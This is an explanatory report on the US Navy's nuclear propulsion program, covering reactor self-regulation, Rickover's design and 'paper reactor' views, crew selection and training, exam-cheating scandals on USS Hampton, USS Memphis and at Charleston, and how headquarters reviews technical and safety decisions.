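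A generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but delayed neutrons slow the rise in power. Fission products release about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 seconds after fission. As long as the reactivity is well below 0.0065, the chain reaction needs these neutrons to keep growing, so their delay limits its speed. In this example, even if the water stayed cool, the power would jump by nearly a fifth and then take about a minute to grow by a further factor of 2.7. But the water is warming, so the reactivity falls to (−0.0002) × (−2) = +0.0004 once the water has regained 3 °C, and to zero after 5 °C.

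With the pumps at the same speed, doubling the power doubles the temperature difference between the water entering the core and the water leaving it. If the water used to enter at 280 °C and leave at 300 °C, it now enters at 270 °C and leaves at 310 °C, and the average is still 290 °C. In a civilian reactor the hotter fuel also absorbs more neutrons, so the average settles a little below 290 °C.

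This feedback can also cause an unwanted rise in power if a burst steam pipe suddenly chills the water, so designers have to allow for that case separately. It doesn't reduce the heat that fission products give off after shutdown. If the water drains away, the chain reaction stops for lack of slow neutrons, but that heat can still melt the core.

General Electric's sodium plant had little or none of this feedback, because beryllium around the fuel slowed the neutrons. Other effects, such as the core expanding as it heats, can steady a sodium reactor. Rickover did not give self-regulation as a reason for dropping sodium, so it is probably better seen as a benefit of water than as the reason for the choice.

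### Margins, spares and slow change

In May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, a House subcommittee asked Rickover how his program kept its reactors safe. *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979) lists ordinary water first among the program's conservative design choices. Industry had long used it, its properties were well known, and its radioactivity was short-lived. Most of the choices on the list would apply to any coolant.

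Rickover's engineers designed for the worst credible circumstances rather than the average or probable ones a statistical approach would have used. They had to allow for battle shock far more violent than the earthquakes that civilian designers planned for. Operators were to run the plant mainly by hand, with as little automatic control as possible. They did not have to react at once to every change in power because the reactor did much of the steadying itself.

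Rickover wanted margin built into the design from the beginning. If the basic design is too tight, he argued, engineers have to add equipment to compensate, which creates new ways to fail. Margin adds weight and expense, though sometimes less than people expect. He told the subcommittee that taking 100 tons of shielding off a typical submarine would make it only 2 percent lighter but raise the crew's radiation exposure tenfold.

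He also required redundancy, meaning that the failure of one component should neither shut the plant down nor damage the reactor. Two pumps that each fail once in a hundred tries will both fail once in ten thousand if their failures are independent. If both pumps have bearings from the same bad batch, the second one adds much less protection.

Engineers call a design with several layers of protection, so that a single failure does not lead to disaster, defense in depth. On a nuclear submarine, fission products would have to get through the fuel cladding, the primary piping or vessel, the reactor compartment and the hull to reach the sea. Rickover did not want anyone to depend on the outer layers. His list called for preventing accidents first and avoiding "undue reliance" on the systems meant to cope with them.

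The same list includes a land prototype for each ship design, but the early program did not always follow this rule. It had no time to build one for the reactor in the Skate class, which followed Nautilus and Seawolf. Westinghouse instead used a test core, a full-size wooden mock-up of the reactor compartment and trials in the old Nautilus prototype. When Rickover's staff could not agree which of two steam generator designs was better, he used both, in different ships.

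The next reactor, S5W, had no prototype either. Its designers had worked on the Nautilus and Skate reactors, and they kept the design close enough to the Nautilus plant that Hewlett and Duncan consider a prototype unnecessary. The Navy's request reached Westinghouse in September 1955, and Electric Boat launched the first submarine with the reactor, USS Skipjack, in May 1958. S5W then became the standard plant for the submarine fleet. Making small changes from one design to the next had partly replaced full-scale testing, and it was much faster.

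The cores still improved despite the slow pace of change. Nautilus traveled 62,000 miles on its first core, 90,000 on its second, and 140,000 on its third. The third core cost about $3 million, compared with $4 million for the first.

### Paper reactors

People kept proposing new reactors, and most sounded better than what the Navy had. Rickover gave his standard reply in a memo of June 5, 1953, which the nuclear engineer Nick Touran has republished as *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*. It divides reactors into academic ones, now usually called paper reactors, and practical ones. The memo describes an academic reactor as simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build. It needs very little development and is not yet being built. A practical reactor is under construction, behind schedule, very expensive, heavy and complicated, and it needs an immense amount of work on apparently trivial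 items, especially corrosion.

The joke has a serious argument behind it. Officials who fund reactors often cannot judge the engineering, so they rely on what designers tell them. Designers of academic reactors have time to write reports, and they speak confidently because they have not yet run into the difficulties. People building actual reactors "speak less and worry more." Officials therefore hear far more about the strengths of untried designs than about their weaknesses.

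The memo's only worked example is a water-cooled reactor, so the memo is not an attack on exotic coolants. On paper, simple uranium rods in water at 600 °F would deliver at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton of fuel, but no such fuel had passed 4,000. Bare uranium reacts violently with water at that temperature, so the rods needed cladding, and eight years of work had not produced a really satisfactory one even for water at 200 °F. General Electric's sodium plant was a practical reactor by Rickover's test, because it was under construction and giving its builders plenty of trouble.

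Touran notes that water-cooled reactors now get more than 60,000 megawatt-days from a ton of fuel, six times the figure Rickover mocked. The memo is a good guide to how far a paper design is from working, but not to which paper designs are worth the effort, since the Nautilus reactor was also a paper design at first.

### Did early success shut out better reactors?

Critics have long accused Naval Reactors of using its control of the field to block smaller, lighter and cheaper designs. In 1955 General Electric and two shipbuilding firms proposed to study reactors for surface ships outside Rickover's control, and later settled on a gas-cooled design. Rickover fought the project for more than three years and killed it late in 1958. Hewlett and Duncan think he was right about the engineering. They also think that senior officers reasonably worried about letting one group decide what the whole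 Navy could try, and that Rickover's absolute certainty did nothing to ease that worry.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (2009) makes a broader version of the complaint, arguing that light water, the ordinary water used in naval and most civilian reactors, came to dominate the power industry despite being considered inferior to other technologies. The argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as people use it. Suppose the tenth sodium plant would be cheaper than the tenth water plant, but utilities have already built ten water plants and no sodium ones. The next buyer compares the eleventh water plant with the first sodium plant and sensibly chooses water. Later buyers do the same, so utilities never build enough sodium plants to bring the cost down, a result economists call lock-in.

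The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) found that civilian utilities had ordered most of the existing plants before actual construction and operating costs were available for the earliest ones.

Duncan (1990) gives the program's side in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*. Naval Reactors studied the main alternatives to pressurized water at length and found a problem with using each at sea. Gas cooling required impossibly good fuel. Liquid metal was corrosive and highly radioactive. Organic liquids broke down under radiation into a tar that fouled the plant. Duncan adds that other navies and most civilian programs also chose pressurized water. Vine's *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* says that utility executives later rejected radical departures from light water when planning new plants.

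The popularity of water-cooled reactors is weak evidence that water was the better choice, because lock-in would also have made them popular. The engineering objections to sodium are stronger evidence, and so is sodium's failure when it got a second chance. From about 1968 Milton Shaw, a Rickover protégé who ran civilian reactor development, put nearly all of its money into a sodium-cooled breeder. In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Rofer (2015) blames Shaw's narrow focus for ending research on other designs and on the loss-of-coolant accidents to which water reactors are prone. If Rickover's methods shut out alternatives here, they did so in favor of sodium, yet the breeder prototype was never finished.

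Rickover did not think water was the best coolant for every reactor. When a congressman asked him in 1957 which type of reactor he would choose for civilian use, he answered, "Gas cooled." A power station, unlike a submarine, can be large and can shut down for a week of repairs while other stations carry the load. The lock-in argument is therefore fairly persuasive for power stations but much less so for submarines, where sodium's drawbacks were serious from the start.

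It has probably grown stronger at sea since then. Under the program's design rules, which Duncan reprints, engineers are to choose materials proven by experience and avoid committing crews to untried systems. These rules are sensible for safety, but they make it very hard for a new type of reactor to get the experience it needs to qualify. A sodium reactor went to sea in 1957 because the Navy had ordered Seawolf before any type of reactor was proven.

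## How are reactor crews chosen, trained and examined?

Rickover wanted people rather than automatic controls to run his reactors, so a lot depends on who is on watch. No team of scientists or engineers sails with the ship. In his 1979 testimony, Rickover said that working with a military force meant accepting high turnover and young, inexperienced sailors. He therefore chose recruits carefully, trained them for a year before they joined a ship, and kept testing them for as long as they ran reactors.

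### Getting in

Consider two applicants: a high-school graduate who wants to be an enlisted operator, and an engineering student who wants to be a submarine officer.

The high-school graduate needs good academic scores and good results on aptitude and entrance tests. In 1979 he also needed a year of algebra with at least a C. The program had raised its academic requirements as it grew, because more students were dropping out of training. A serious offense ruled an applicant out, and frequent traffic violations could too if they suggested recklessness. Anyone who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy permanently lost his job on reactors, however well he did afterwards.

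The Navy first checks the engineering student's grades and her courses in math and science. At least two senior engineers from headquarters then interview her, according to a 2003 NASA description. Finally, the director of Naval Reactors, a four-star admiral, interviews her and personally decides whether to accept her. Every officer who applies to run a reactor in the fleet goes through this process. By 1979 the program had trained some 7,000 officers, or about 250 a year, and Rickover had also interviewed the candidates he rejected.

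Senior naval officers kept asking Rickover to stop interviewing candidates and instead set academic standards, admit everyone who met them, and let the course weed out those who couldn't pass. He replied that college grades had lost much of their meaning since the mid-1960s, and that interviews let the Navy reject candidates who were bound to fail before it spent money training them. He also thought that some people could pass the course and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea under difficult conditions.

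Neither claim is easy to test. The Navy never let the rejected candidates run reactors, so nobody can compare them with the ones it accepted. If Rickover's notoriously harsh interviews turned away good people, the accident record would not show it. The practice may do more good by making the director responsible for the choice than by selecting better candidates. An admiral who has accepted every officer himself cannot blame a personnel office for sending him the wrong ones. But he does not interview the enlisted operators, who made up about 40,000 of the 47,000 people trained by 1979.

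### A year of school

Most of the training now takes place in Charleston, South Carolina. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes these stages:

| Stage | Enlisted operator | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Boot camp, then Nuclear Field "A" School for mathematics and hands-on work with equipment | College degree with technical courses |
| Nuclear Power School | 24 weeks at first-year college level | 24 weeks at graduate level |
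| Training reactor | 24 weeks | 24 weeks |
| First ship | Qualifies again on that ship's plant | Qualifies again on that ship's plant |

At Nuclear Power School, officers and enlisted sailors both study thermodynamics, reactor principles and the basics of radiation. Officers cover these in more depth and also take subjects such as electrical engineering and reactor dynamics (how a reactor's power changes over time). In Rickover's day, headquarters approved the curriculum so that nobody could lower the standard without understanding what it was for.

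In the second 24 weeks, students take more classes and stand watch on a real reactor under an instructor's supervision. To qualify, they must show that they can run the plant normally and handle equipment failures and other emergencies, which the Navy calls casualties. They also practice on simulators, some of which reproduce a submarine's engine room so that a whole team can train together.

NASA reported in 2003 that the program's schools took about 3,000 students a year. The program had trained more than 107,000 operators by then and more than 158,000 by the end of 2024, which is nearly 2,400 a year over 21 and a half years. If the schools kept taking 3,000 students a year, about a fifth of them never qualified. This is only a rough estimate of the failure rate, because the 3,000 may include experienced sailors on advanced courses and the two totals may not count quite the same people.

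The Navy used to lose fairly little when it failed a nuclear student. In 1979, enlisted trainees learned an ordinary naval trade, such as electrician's mate, alongside sailors bound for conventional ships. Those who then failed the nuclear course could go straight to a conventional engine room, so instructors had little reason to pass a weak student just to avoid wasting his training.

### Why operators learn theory

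An operator needs theory to work out what is happening in the plant and therefore which procedure to follow. Suppose the reactor's power starts to climb though nobody has moved a control rod. An operator who has only memorized procedures might suspect a fault in the reactor. One who knows that cooler water raises the power will check whether someone has opened the throttle or steam is escaping from a broken pipe, either of which would cool the water. If he finds a steam leak, he still follows the written procedure for it.

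The layout of the control room can help or hinder the operator. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began, so the operators had to pick out the important ones. According to NASA, designers of naval plants strictly limit alarms to those that need a response from the operator. The crew must tell the captain about any unexpected alarm they cannot clear.

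Knowledge of theory could also tempt a clever operator to improvise. The program insists that operators follow procedures strictly, but also expects them to speak up when something looks wrong. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director from 1996 to 2004, reconciled the two by saying that people must follow a procedure exactly or, if it does not fit the conditions, stop work until someone has rewritten it. An operator who thinks a procedure is wrong may therefore refuse to continue but may not improvise a new one.

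This rule suits maintenance better than emergencies. A technician can stop work and wait for an answer, but the crew of a submarine losing power in deep water may not have time. Crews presumably drill their emergency procedures so often partly because practice should reveal any mismatch between the procedure and the plant before a real emergency. Headquarters also has a ship test some new procedures under controlled conditions before issuing them to the whole fleet.

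### Qualifying on the ship

Before the two newcomers can take over a watch on their first ship, they have to learn its plant and qualify again. After that, they must requalify every two years by passing a written examination and sometimes an oral one. Most ships give all their operators a written examination at least once a month, on top of lectures and drills. The captain, the second in command and the engineering officer are exempt from the two-year rule, but they oversee the training and teach many of the sessions. The captain also reports on the training in regular letters to the director.

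To rise further, the officer has to pass a comprehensive engineering exam that headquarters administers. Before she can command a nuclear ship, she also has to complete a course at headquarters in running its reactor plant. One instructor there lectures on megacuries of radioactivity and the next on picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The course covers such small amounts because a captain who worries about them is expected never to have to deal with large ones.

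The captain of a nuclear ship is a trained reactor engineer who has also learned tactics and navigation. If an operator reports an odd reading, she can judge for herself whether it matters.

### How outsiders examine a crew

Shipmates write and grade most of a crew's tests, so the Navy also sends examiners from outside. A team from the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board visits each ship once a year for an Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. The team has four to seven members, at least one of them a senior officer who has already commanded a ship. Over two or three days they:

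- give written examinations to the entire engineering department
- question selected crew members in person
- watch the crew handle simulated emergencies in the engine room
- go through all the department's records.

These methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A sailor can memorize answers for a written exam, but he will find it harder to bluff an experienced officer who keeps asking why. A drill shows whether the watch can work as a team. The records include the ship's own reviews of mistakes too small to report to headquarters, and the examiners can use these to judge whether the crew finds and fixes its own problems.

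The Chief of Naval Operations set up the examining boards, which report to both the command above the ship and Naval Reactors, so the captain's immediate superiors and the director of Naval Reactors learn how the crew did. The captain is responsible for the training, so a bad result reflects directly on her. This gives captains a strong reason to train their crews well, but also a reason to make the results look better than they are, as people on some ships did.

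### False records on USS Hampton

The water around a reactor core must be very pure because the wrong chemistry corrodes metal. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the attack submarine USS Hampton had been skipping checks of the reactor water and inventing the results. According to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*, the preliminary investigation found that they had missed a required daily analysis for more than a month. Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud cheating* reports that, according to the final report, crew members had also falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006, and some had cheated on officer advancement examinations. The Navy disciplined 11 officers and sailors and dismissed the captain and the chief engineer. It found no damage to the reactor core.

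Other members of the Hampton's squadron had found the false records during a routine examination. The outside checks worked in this case, but late. If examiners come once a year, a crew that starts falsifying its logs the week after they leave may not be caught for months.

The Hampton is also a fair test of safety culture in the strict sense, because only habit and conscience make a sailor take each water sample. Bad water chemistry does its damage slowly, so a sailor who skips today's sample will see nothing go wrong tomorrow. Several people on the Hampton lapsed at once, including officers whom the director had presumably interviewed and accepted.

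### Answer keys on USS Memphis

In November 2010 the Navy learned that a junior officer on the submarine USS Memphis had the answer key to a training examination in his email. Within two weeks it removed the captain, Commander Charles Maher, while it was still investigating ten of his crew, according to The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010). Nobody accused Maher of taking part, but the Navy said he had allowed a climate in which people did not uphold its standards of integrity.

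The Navy punished 13 people, about a tenth of the submarine's crew. According to the investigators' report, which the Associated Press obtained (*AP Enterprise exam cheating scandal hits Navy sub*), sailors cheated openly. They received answers by email before qualification examinations, took tests with no proctor in the room, and asked officers for the answer keys. They were also encouraged to "use their time wisely" during breaks, which one sailor took as a hint to look up the answers.

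The Navy called the case a rare lapse. A spokesman for Naval Reactors said that 16,000 nuclear-trained officers and sailors took several examinations a year, and that on average only one or two cheating cases a year led to anyone losing their nuclear qualifications. But three former submarine officers told the Associated Press that such shortcuts were common. One of them, Christopher Brownfield, said cheating had been "almost universal" on his submarine, USS Hartford. When he later taught at the Navy's submarine school, he heard similar stories from members of about a dozen other crews.

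The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Culture Problem Surfaces from the Deep* (2010) includes a first-person account from a former Hartford officer, almost certainly Brownfield. He needed five attempts to pass the "basic" qualification examination. Without his knowledge, senior crew members had falsified his scores to avoid attention from headquarters. If his account is right, close oversight meant to expose weak training had given people a reason to hide it.

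The former officers disagreed about whether the tests were too hard. Brownfield said they had become so hard that they had little to do with the daily work of running a reactor. John Fischer, who had helped to oversee examinations from a base in Washington State, said they were supposed to be hard. The Navy expected some people to fail, because the failures showed where a crew needed more training. Both could be right. A test that some people are meant to fail is a good way to find weaknesses, as long as nobody uses the scores to compare ships, because captains who compete over scores will be embarrassed by the failures.

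The investigation gives this explanation some support. Some of the ship's mechanical operators decided to cheat partly because the questions did not match the answers the graders expected. After the ship fixed the examination, five of the eight sailors who had been using answer keys stopped.

This evidence doesn't prove that cheating was common across the fleet. Brownfield's stories from other ships are secondhand, and the two other critics who called cheating widespread spoke anonymously. A later complaint claimed that people well beyond the Memphis had got away with cheating, but the Navy investigated it and found it unsubstantiated (*The Christian Science Monitor's Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*). The former officers also agreed with the Navy that the reactors were safe. But the official figure of one or two cases a year could include only the cheating that the Navy had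 found. When the spokesman gave that figure in 2011, a much larger cheating ring had been operating at Charleston for at least four years.

### The Charleston ring

At Charleston, experienced enlisted instructors on a moored training ship cheated on the written test to qualify as an engineering watch supervisor. Sometime before 2007, someone had copied the master file of tests and answers from a Navy computer. The instructors shared it by personal email, on discs and on thumb drives, and called it the "Pencil Files." Burns (2014), in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*, reported that the file held the answers to all 600 questions on five versions of the test. Each sailor learned which version he would get from a tip known as the "Pencil Number."

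Lax security made this easy. The training unit used the five versions in a predictable order, and the questions had barely changed since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes. The officer who approved the tests had held the post only briefly and did not know about the cheating. Officers who move on every few years may never learn that they are approving the same test as their predecessor.

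No inspection exposed the ring. In February 2014 a chief electronics technician reported it to his superiors, a few weeks after news broke that Air Force officers had cheated on examinations at a nuclear missile base in Montana. The investigators concluded that the news had made him more afraid of getting caught, and that this fear finally outweighed the pressure to go along with the group. The Navy first put about 30 of the unit's 150 watch-standers under investigation, according to Garamone (2014), in *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School*. The number of people implicated later rose to 78. Admiral John Richardson, then the director of Naval Reactors, dealt with them as follows:

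| Outcome by August 2014 | Sailors |
|---|---|
| Removed from the nuclear program and discharged from the Navy | 34 |
| Punishment suspended because of a minimal part in the cheating | 2 |
| Exonerated | 32 |
| Still under criminal investigation, as suspected ringleaders | 10 |

Investigators conducted more than 950 interviews and looked for cheating elsewhere, and Richardson believed it had not spread beyond the one unit. He said the reactors had been operating safely throughout, which is plausible because a sailor who cheats on a written test still has to perform in front of supervisors and in drills.

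Charleston reflects worse on the program's culture than the Hampton does, though. The scheme lasted at least seven years at a site meant to teach new operators the program's standards. The program relies on sailors to report small problems against their own interest, but many at Charleston hid a serious one. Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, reported that 32 people aboard the ship had known about the scheme, and that seven of them said they had kept quiet because they feared repercussions.

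The case also shows a weakness in using test scores to supervise a crew. An inspector checking a ship's records may notice missing or implausible readings, as perhaps happened on the Hampton. But a sailor who cheats successfully on a test gets a good score, which is what the inspector hopes to see. Oral questions and drills are much harder to fake, so the Navy has good reason not to rely on written tests alone.

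Naval Reactors tightened its control of the examinations, and Richardson promised more ethics training and less pressure on the site's roughly 300 instructors. The investigators had advised that security and personal integrity would not be enough unless the Navy also gave people less reason to cheat. The Memphis case suggests they were right, since most of the sailors who used answer keys there stopped once the examination made sense.

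## How does headquarters make and check technical decisions?

A crew that thinks a procedure is wrong can stop work, but only headquarters can approve a new procedure. Headquarters must also approve almost every detail of a reactor's design. NASA's 2003 study is the fullest public account of this approval process, but program officials helped write and check it, so it is a better guide to how the process should work than to how often it fails.

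### Who works there

Headquarters had about 380 staff in 2003, including 300 engineers, but a program official said two months later that only about half the staff were technical. Houston's 2026 statement to senators doesn't include a total, and the Department of Energy's figure of 246 excludes the Navy's own staff.

Some 25 section heads reported directly to the director. One section might be responsible for valves and another for materials or electrical systems, while project officers looked after particular ships. Group heads worked under the section heads, and engineers who handled individual problems worked under the group heads, so only two levels separated the director from a junior engineer. The sections' responsibilities overlapped on purpose. A faulty pump would involve the section for that kind of component, the section for fluid systems, the ship's project officer, and perhaps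 the materials and reactor safety sections.

The director also received regular letters from outside headquarters:

| Writer | How often |
|---|---|
| Heads of field offices and their technical assistants | Every two weeks |
| General managers of the prime contractors | Every two weeks |
| Many of the managers just below them | Every four weeks |
| Captain of a ship in for maintenance | Every month |
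| Captain of a ship in operation | Every three months |

Under these rules, the captains of today's 81 nuclear submarines and carriers would together send at least 324 letters a year. The heads of the field offices and contractors also spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks. Letter writers also had to discuss each subject with the responsible engineers at headquarters, so the letters did not bypass those engineers.

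Rickover wanted key people to use such reports to tell him in plain English what problems they had found, what they were doing about them and what help they needed. He explained this in a 1979 article for government managers, which Yang reprints in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. He dismissed "management information systems" as gimmicks for managers who would not make the effort to find out for themselves. Letters from several people at one site also make it harder to hide a problem. If a laboratory manager leaves out a cracked pipe, the program's representative at the laboratory may still report it.

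### Following one change

Take a valve whose seal wears out too soon. Engineers at the Bettis laboratory want to replace it with a seal made of a different material. Going by NASA's description, the change would go through these steps:

1. Bettis writes a recommendation without first asking headquarters what answer it would like. Experts in all the related fields at the laboratory review it. If one of them thinks the new material will crack, the recommendation must include that objection and explain why Bettis rejected it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, they must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.
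2. At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the valve asks other sections for comments, consults more experienced colleagues and decides whether to approve the change.
3. The engineer writes a reply and circulates it to two lists of people. Those on the first list have to agree to it in writing, which the program calls concurrence. Those on the second only get a copy, but they can ask the engineer to add someone to the first list.
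4. A copy on pink tissue paper goes to the admiral. If he questions it, the letter goes on hold until the author, usually with the section head, has satisfied him. He can also bring in experts from other fields.
5. Each engineer on the first list considers whether the change is acceptable in his or her own specialty and whether it makes sense overall. A materials expert who likes the new material should still refuse to sign if she thinks the seal is too hard to install.
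6. If the engineers cannot agree, their section heads may step in. If that fails, whoever still objects writes a dissent. The admiral then discusses both the proposal and the dissent, and either decides or orders more analysis.
7. If the letter changes substantially along the way, the author goes back to everyone who has already signed, or circulates a new version with another pink copy.
8. Bettis receives the decision, and should still object if it thinks headquarters has made a technical mistake.

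All this happens in writing. In 2003 staff could exchange official information by telephone if they wrote it up afterwards, but they could not take action by email. The program also encouraged engineers to write "Why?" documents recording the reasons for technical decisions, so that their successors would not have to guess. Rickover thought writing an argument down exposed weaknesses that people missed in conversation.

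The pink copies date from Rickover's time. According to Yang, in *Rickover's Lessons*, he collected the carbon copies of everything his staff wrote, including drafts, and read them at home every night. His officers protested that they could not keep track of every draft their people wrote. He replied that it was up to them to make sure he did not know more about their sections than they did. By 2003 the pink was the author's best attempt at a finished letter rather than a rough draft, but the admiral in charge still got it when the author first circulated the letter, before colleagues could smooth over their disagreements.

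The process can be slow, so headquarters has a quicker one for urgent problems. It still requires a written record and all the necessary reviews. In 2003, the staff spent about 36 hours evaluating a question about an electrical circuit, then restricted how crews could operate the plant. Engineers worked overtime on a permanent fix. If there is no time to settle an argument, headquarters sometimes chooses the more cautious option and relaxes it later.

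A right to dissent does little good if people are afraid to use it. Naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes, which makes it harder for a captain to use rank to win an argument about metals with an ensign who knows more. Admiral Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. If nobody objected, managers still had to make sure that someone examined the issue critically.

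But program officials also said that most minority opinions concerned very minor differences. Engineers may resolve larger disagreements before they reach the admiral, or they may choose not to press them. NASA's study does not give the number of dissents or how often the admiral upheld one, so it does not show which explanation is right.

### One person responsible, many signatures

Rickover wrote in 1979 that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible." He disliked committees, extra layers of managers, and programs split into parts with nobody in charge of the whole. A letter signed by six sections seems to share responsibility in much the way he criticized.

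Suppose five engineers independently review the new valve seal, and each has a 50 percent chance of spotting a flaw in it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Now suppose each engineer skims the letter, assuming the other four will read it properly. If this cuts each one's chance of spotting the flaw to 10 percent, the chance that all five miss it rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. That is higher than the 50 percent chance that one careful reviewer would miss it.

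Rickover held that a second signature makes another person responsible without relieving the first signer, so nobody can blame a failure on a committee. "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," he said of responsibility. The engineer who wrote the letter is responsible for the whole change, no matter who else signed it. Each person who concurred is responsible for that judgment, and the admiral is responsible for everything.

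This works only if people expect to still be in the job when a part fails. Rickover wanted his staff to treat a job as if they owned it and would stay in it indefinitely. An engineer who plans to move on in two years has less reason to worry about a part that may fail in ten.

Headquarters recruits for the long term. In 2003, three senior staff members and the admiral in charge interviewed every engineering candidate. Those he chose committed to five years and spent six months at a reactor engineering school at Bettis. The program then invited the best of them to stay. Houston still describes a "career-for-life" model and repeats Rickover's saying that people, not organizations, get things done.

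### Safety without a veto

The engineer who approved the valve seal, and that engineer's section, remained responsible for its safety. Many organizations that run dangerous machinery give that job to a separate department. Naval Reactors had a Reactor Safety and Analysis section in 2003, but it was one of about 25 sections and had no special veto. Headquarters also had no separate quality office.

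The safety section analyzed hypothetical accidents, followed problems at civilian reactors and advised the rest of headquarters. Its head had no equipment to deliver, and so had less reason than other section heads to trade safety against cost. When an engineer recognized that a change involved safety, the change either needed the safety section's agreement or was copied to the section for information. If the section disagreed with the others, the dispute went to the admiral like any other.

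Any section on the concurrence list can hold up a letter until the admiral decides, so the lack of a veto matters less than it seems. The bigger gap is that the letter's author draws up the list. If he does not realize that a new seal affects safety, the safety section may hear about it only if someone else notices.

Each of the two design laboratories had independent safety committees, which could comment on a proposal but not approve or reject it. The general manager settled any disagreement. For a new reactor, one laboratory led the design and the other reviewed it. Headquarters did not normally recheck all the calculations, but it could ask the reviewing laboratory to do so.

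The main argument for this arrangement is that engineers may neglect safety if they think it is another department's job. NASA's team also pointed out that every extra person with a veto takes some authority away from the manager in charge and makes that manager less accountable for the result. Also, independent reviewers often know less about the current state of a project because they do not work on it.

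Someone also has to weigh safety against getting the work done. The S1W prototype in Idaho originally had so many safety interlocks, which shut a plant down automatically, that it could not run. Rickover had some disabled. Because a reactor is safest when it is off, an office responsible only for safety might have refused.

Much of the case against the arrangement comes from NASA's experience. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) rejected NASA officials' claim that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. NASA's safety offices depended for money on the programs they were supposed to watch, and their staff had not spoken up about the long history of foam strikes.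 The board wanted an independent safety office with the power to stop a launch.

NASA's benchmarking team called Naval Reactors world-class but did not recommend copying its embedded safety section. The team proposed stronger independent engineering and safety bodies for NASA and suggested a possible model, the Navy's SUBSAFE program, which keeps water out of submarines and divides authority between separate offices. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004), published by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, similarly suggested that the Department of Energy separate its role as nuclear safety authority from its job of running programs.

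The shuttle's record shows that telling everyone they are responsible for safety achieves little by itself. NASA also had a separate safety department when it lost Columbia, so having one does not guarantee safety. Naval Reactors can probably manage without a veto because the engineers who make the decisions are experts and many stay for decades. Its reactors are also more forgiving than a shuttle because, as NASA noted, they have large safety margins and usually give people a long time to respond to a failure.

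The weak point in this arrangement is that the admiral settles every dispute about safety. If he pushes too hard to get ships to sea, nobody else at headquarters can overrule him. Bowman described his organization to the House Committee on Science in October 2003, at a hearing on the Columbia accident. SpaceNews reported that Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, said the hearing had reinforced his belief in independent oversight.

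### What happens to a small fault

The program's triangle of deficiencies, near misses and incidents is a version of one that the safety writer H. W. Heinrich made famous. Its purpose is to get people to deal with small problems before they contribute to large ones. The level of a problem also determines who has to look at it:

- The crew investigates a deficiency itself, and outside examiners later check how well it did so.
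- A near miss typically gets a formal management review, and headquarters gets involved in some cases.
- After an incident, the captain must write a report that goes directly to the director, and headquarters always gets involved.

Bettis could have learned about the valve seal from a test run by sailors. Suppose they find that a closed valve lets a little water through. A second valve in the same pipe holds, so nothing else happens.

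The people involved quickly meet for what the program calls a critique, which is supposed to establish the facts rather than assign blame. For the most significant events, senior managers then hold a second meeting about the underlying causes. The program sorts causes into four categories, and one event can have several:

| Category | Possible cause of the leak |
|---|---|
| Material | The seal wore out sooner than expected |
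| Procedures | The instructions called for too few inspections |
| Personnel | A sailor had noticed a drip but not reported it |
| Design | The valve closed too hard and ground down the seal |

Each cause needs its own remedy. The crew can replace the seal that day, but the next one will wear out too if nothing else changes, so the ship's report has to include a proposal for preventing another leak. Engineers at headquarters review the proposal, and other organizations in the program get the report so they can check their own valves. If the remedy is a new material, Bettis writes a recommendation, which starts the eight steps.

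Headquarters considers the problem solved only after somebody has tracked each remedy to completion and later checked that it worked. If the new seals leak as well, the engineers have either misunderstood the cause or chosen the wrong remedy, and they have to try again.

Most of the reports that GAO's auditors read in 1991 were about faults as small as this one. Fixing such faults is useful, but the triangle also depends on small faults and disasters having the same causes. This is often true of sloppy maintenance but less likely to be true of a rare design error, which might give no warning before it causes a disaster.

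The system also relies on people to report their own mistakes. A critique that avoids blame should make this easier, but the Navy still punishes serious misconduct. Some sailors at Charleston kept quiet about the cheating because they feared repercussions, and they probably would not have trusted a promise that a critique was only about facts.

### Learning from other people's disasters

An organization that has never had a reactor accident may start to doubt that it could have one. Matthews and colleagues describe "practical drift," in which workers gradually depart from strict rules because their daily work never resembles the emergencies the rules are for. Naval Reactors tries to counter this by teaching its staff about accidents elsewhere. They study Three Mile Island, the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, and the 1961 accident at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, which killed three men. They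 also study the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

The Knolls laboratory has taught a three-hour seminar on the Challenger accident since 1996. By May 2003 it had given the seminar 143 times, to more than 5,000 people in total. At the May session, a materials engineer explained how a rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets and described the events that led to the accident. The general manager of Knolls then led a discussion.

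The seminar draws on a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who calls the underlying problem the normalization of deviance. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA gradually accepted the damage as normal. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. At Naval Reactors, an objection like theirs should have reached the admiral as a written dissent. The seminar therefore teaches managers to seek out minority opinions.

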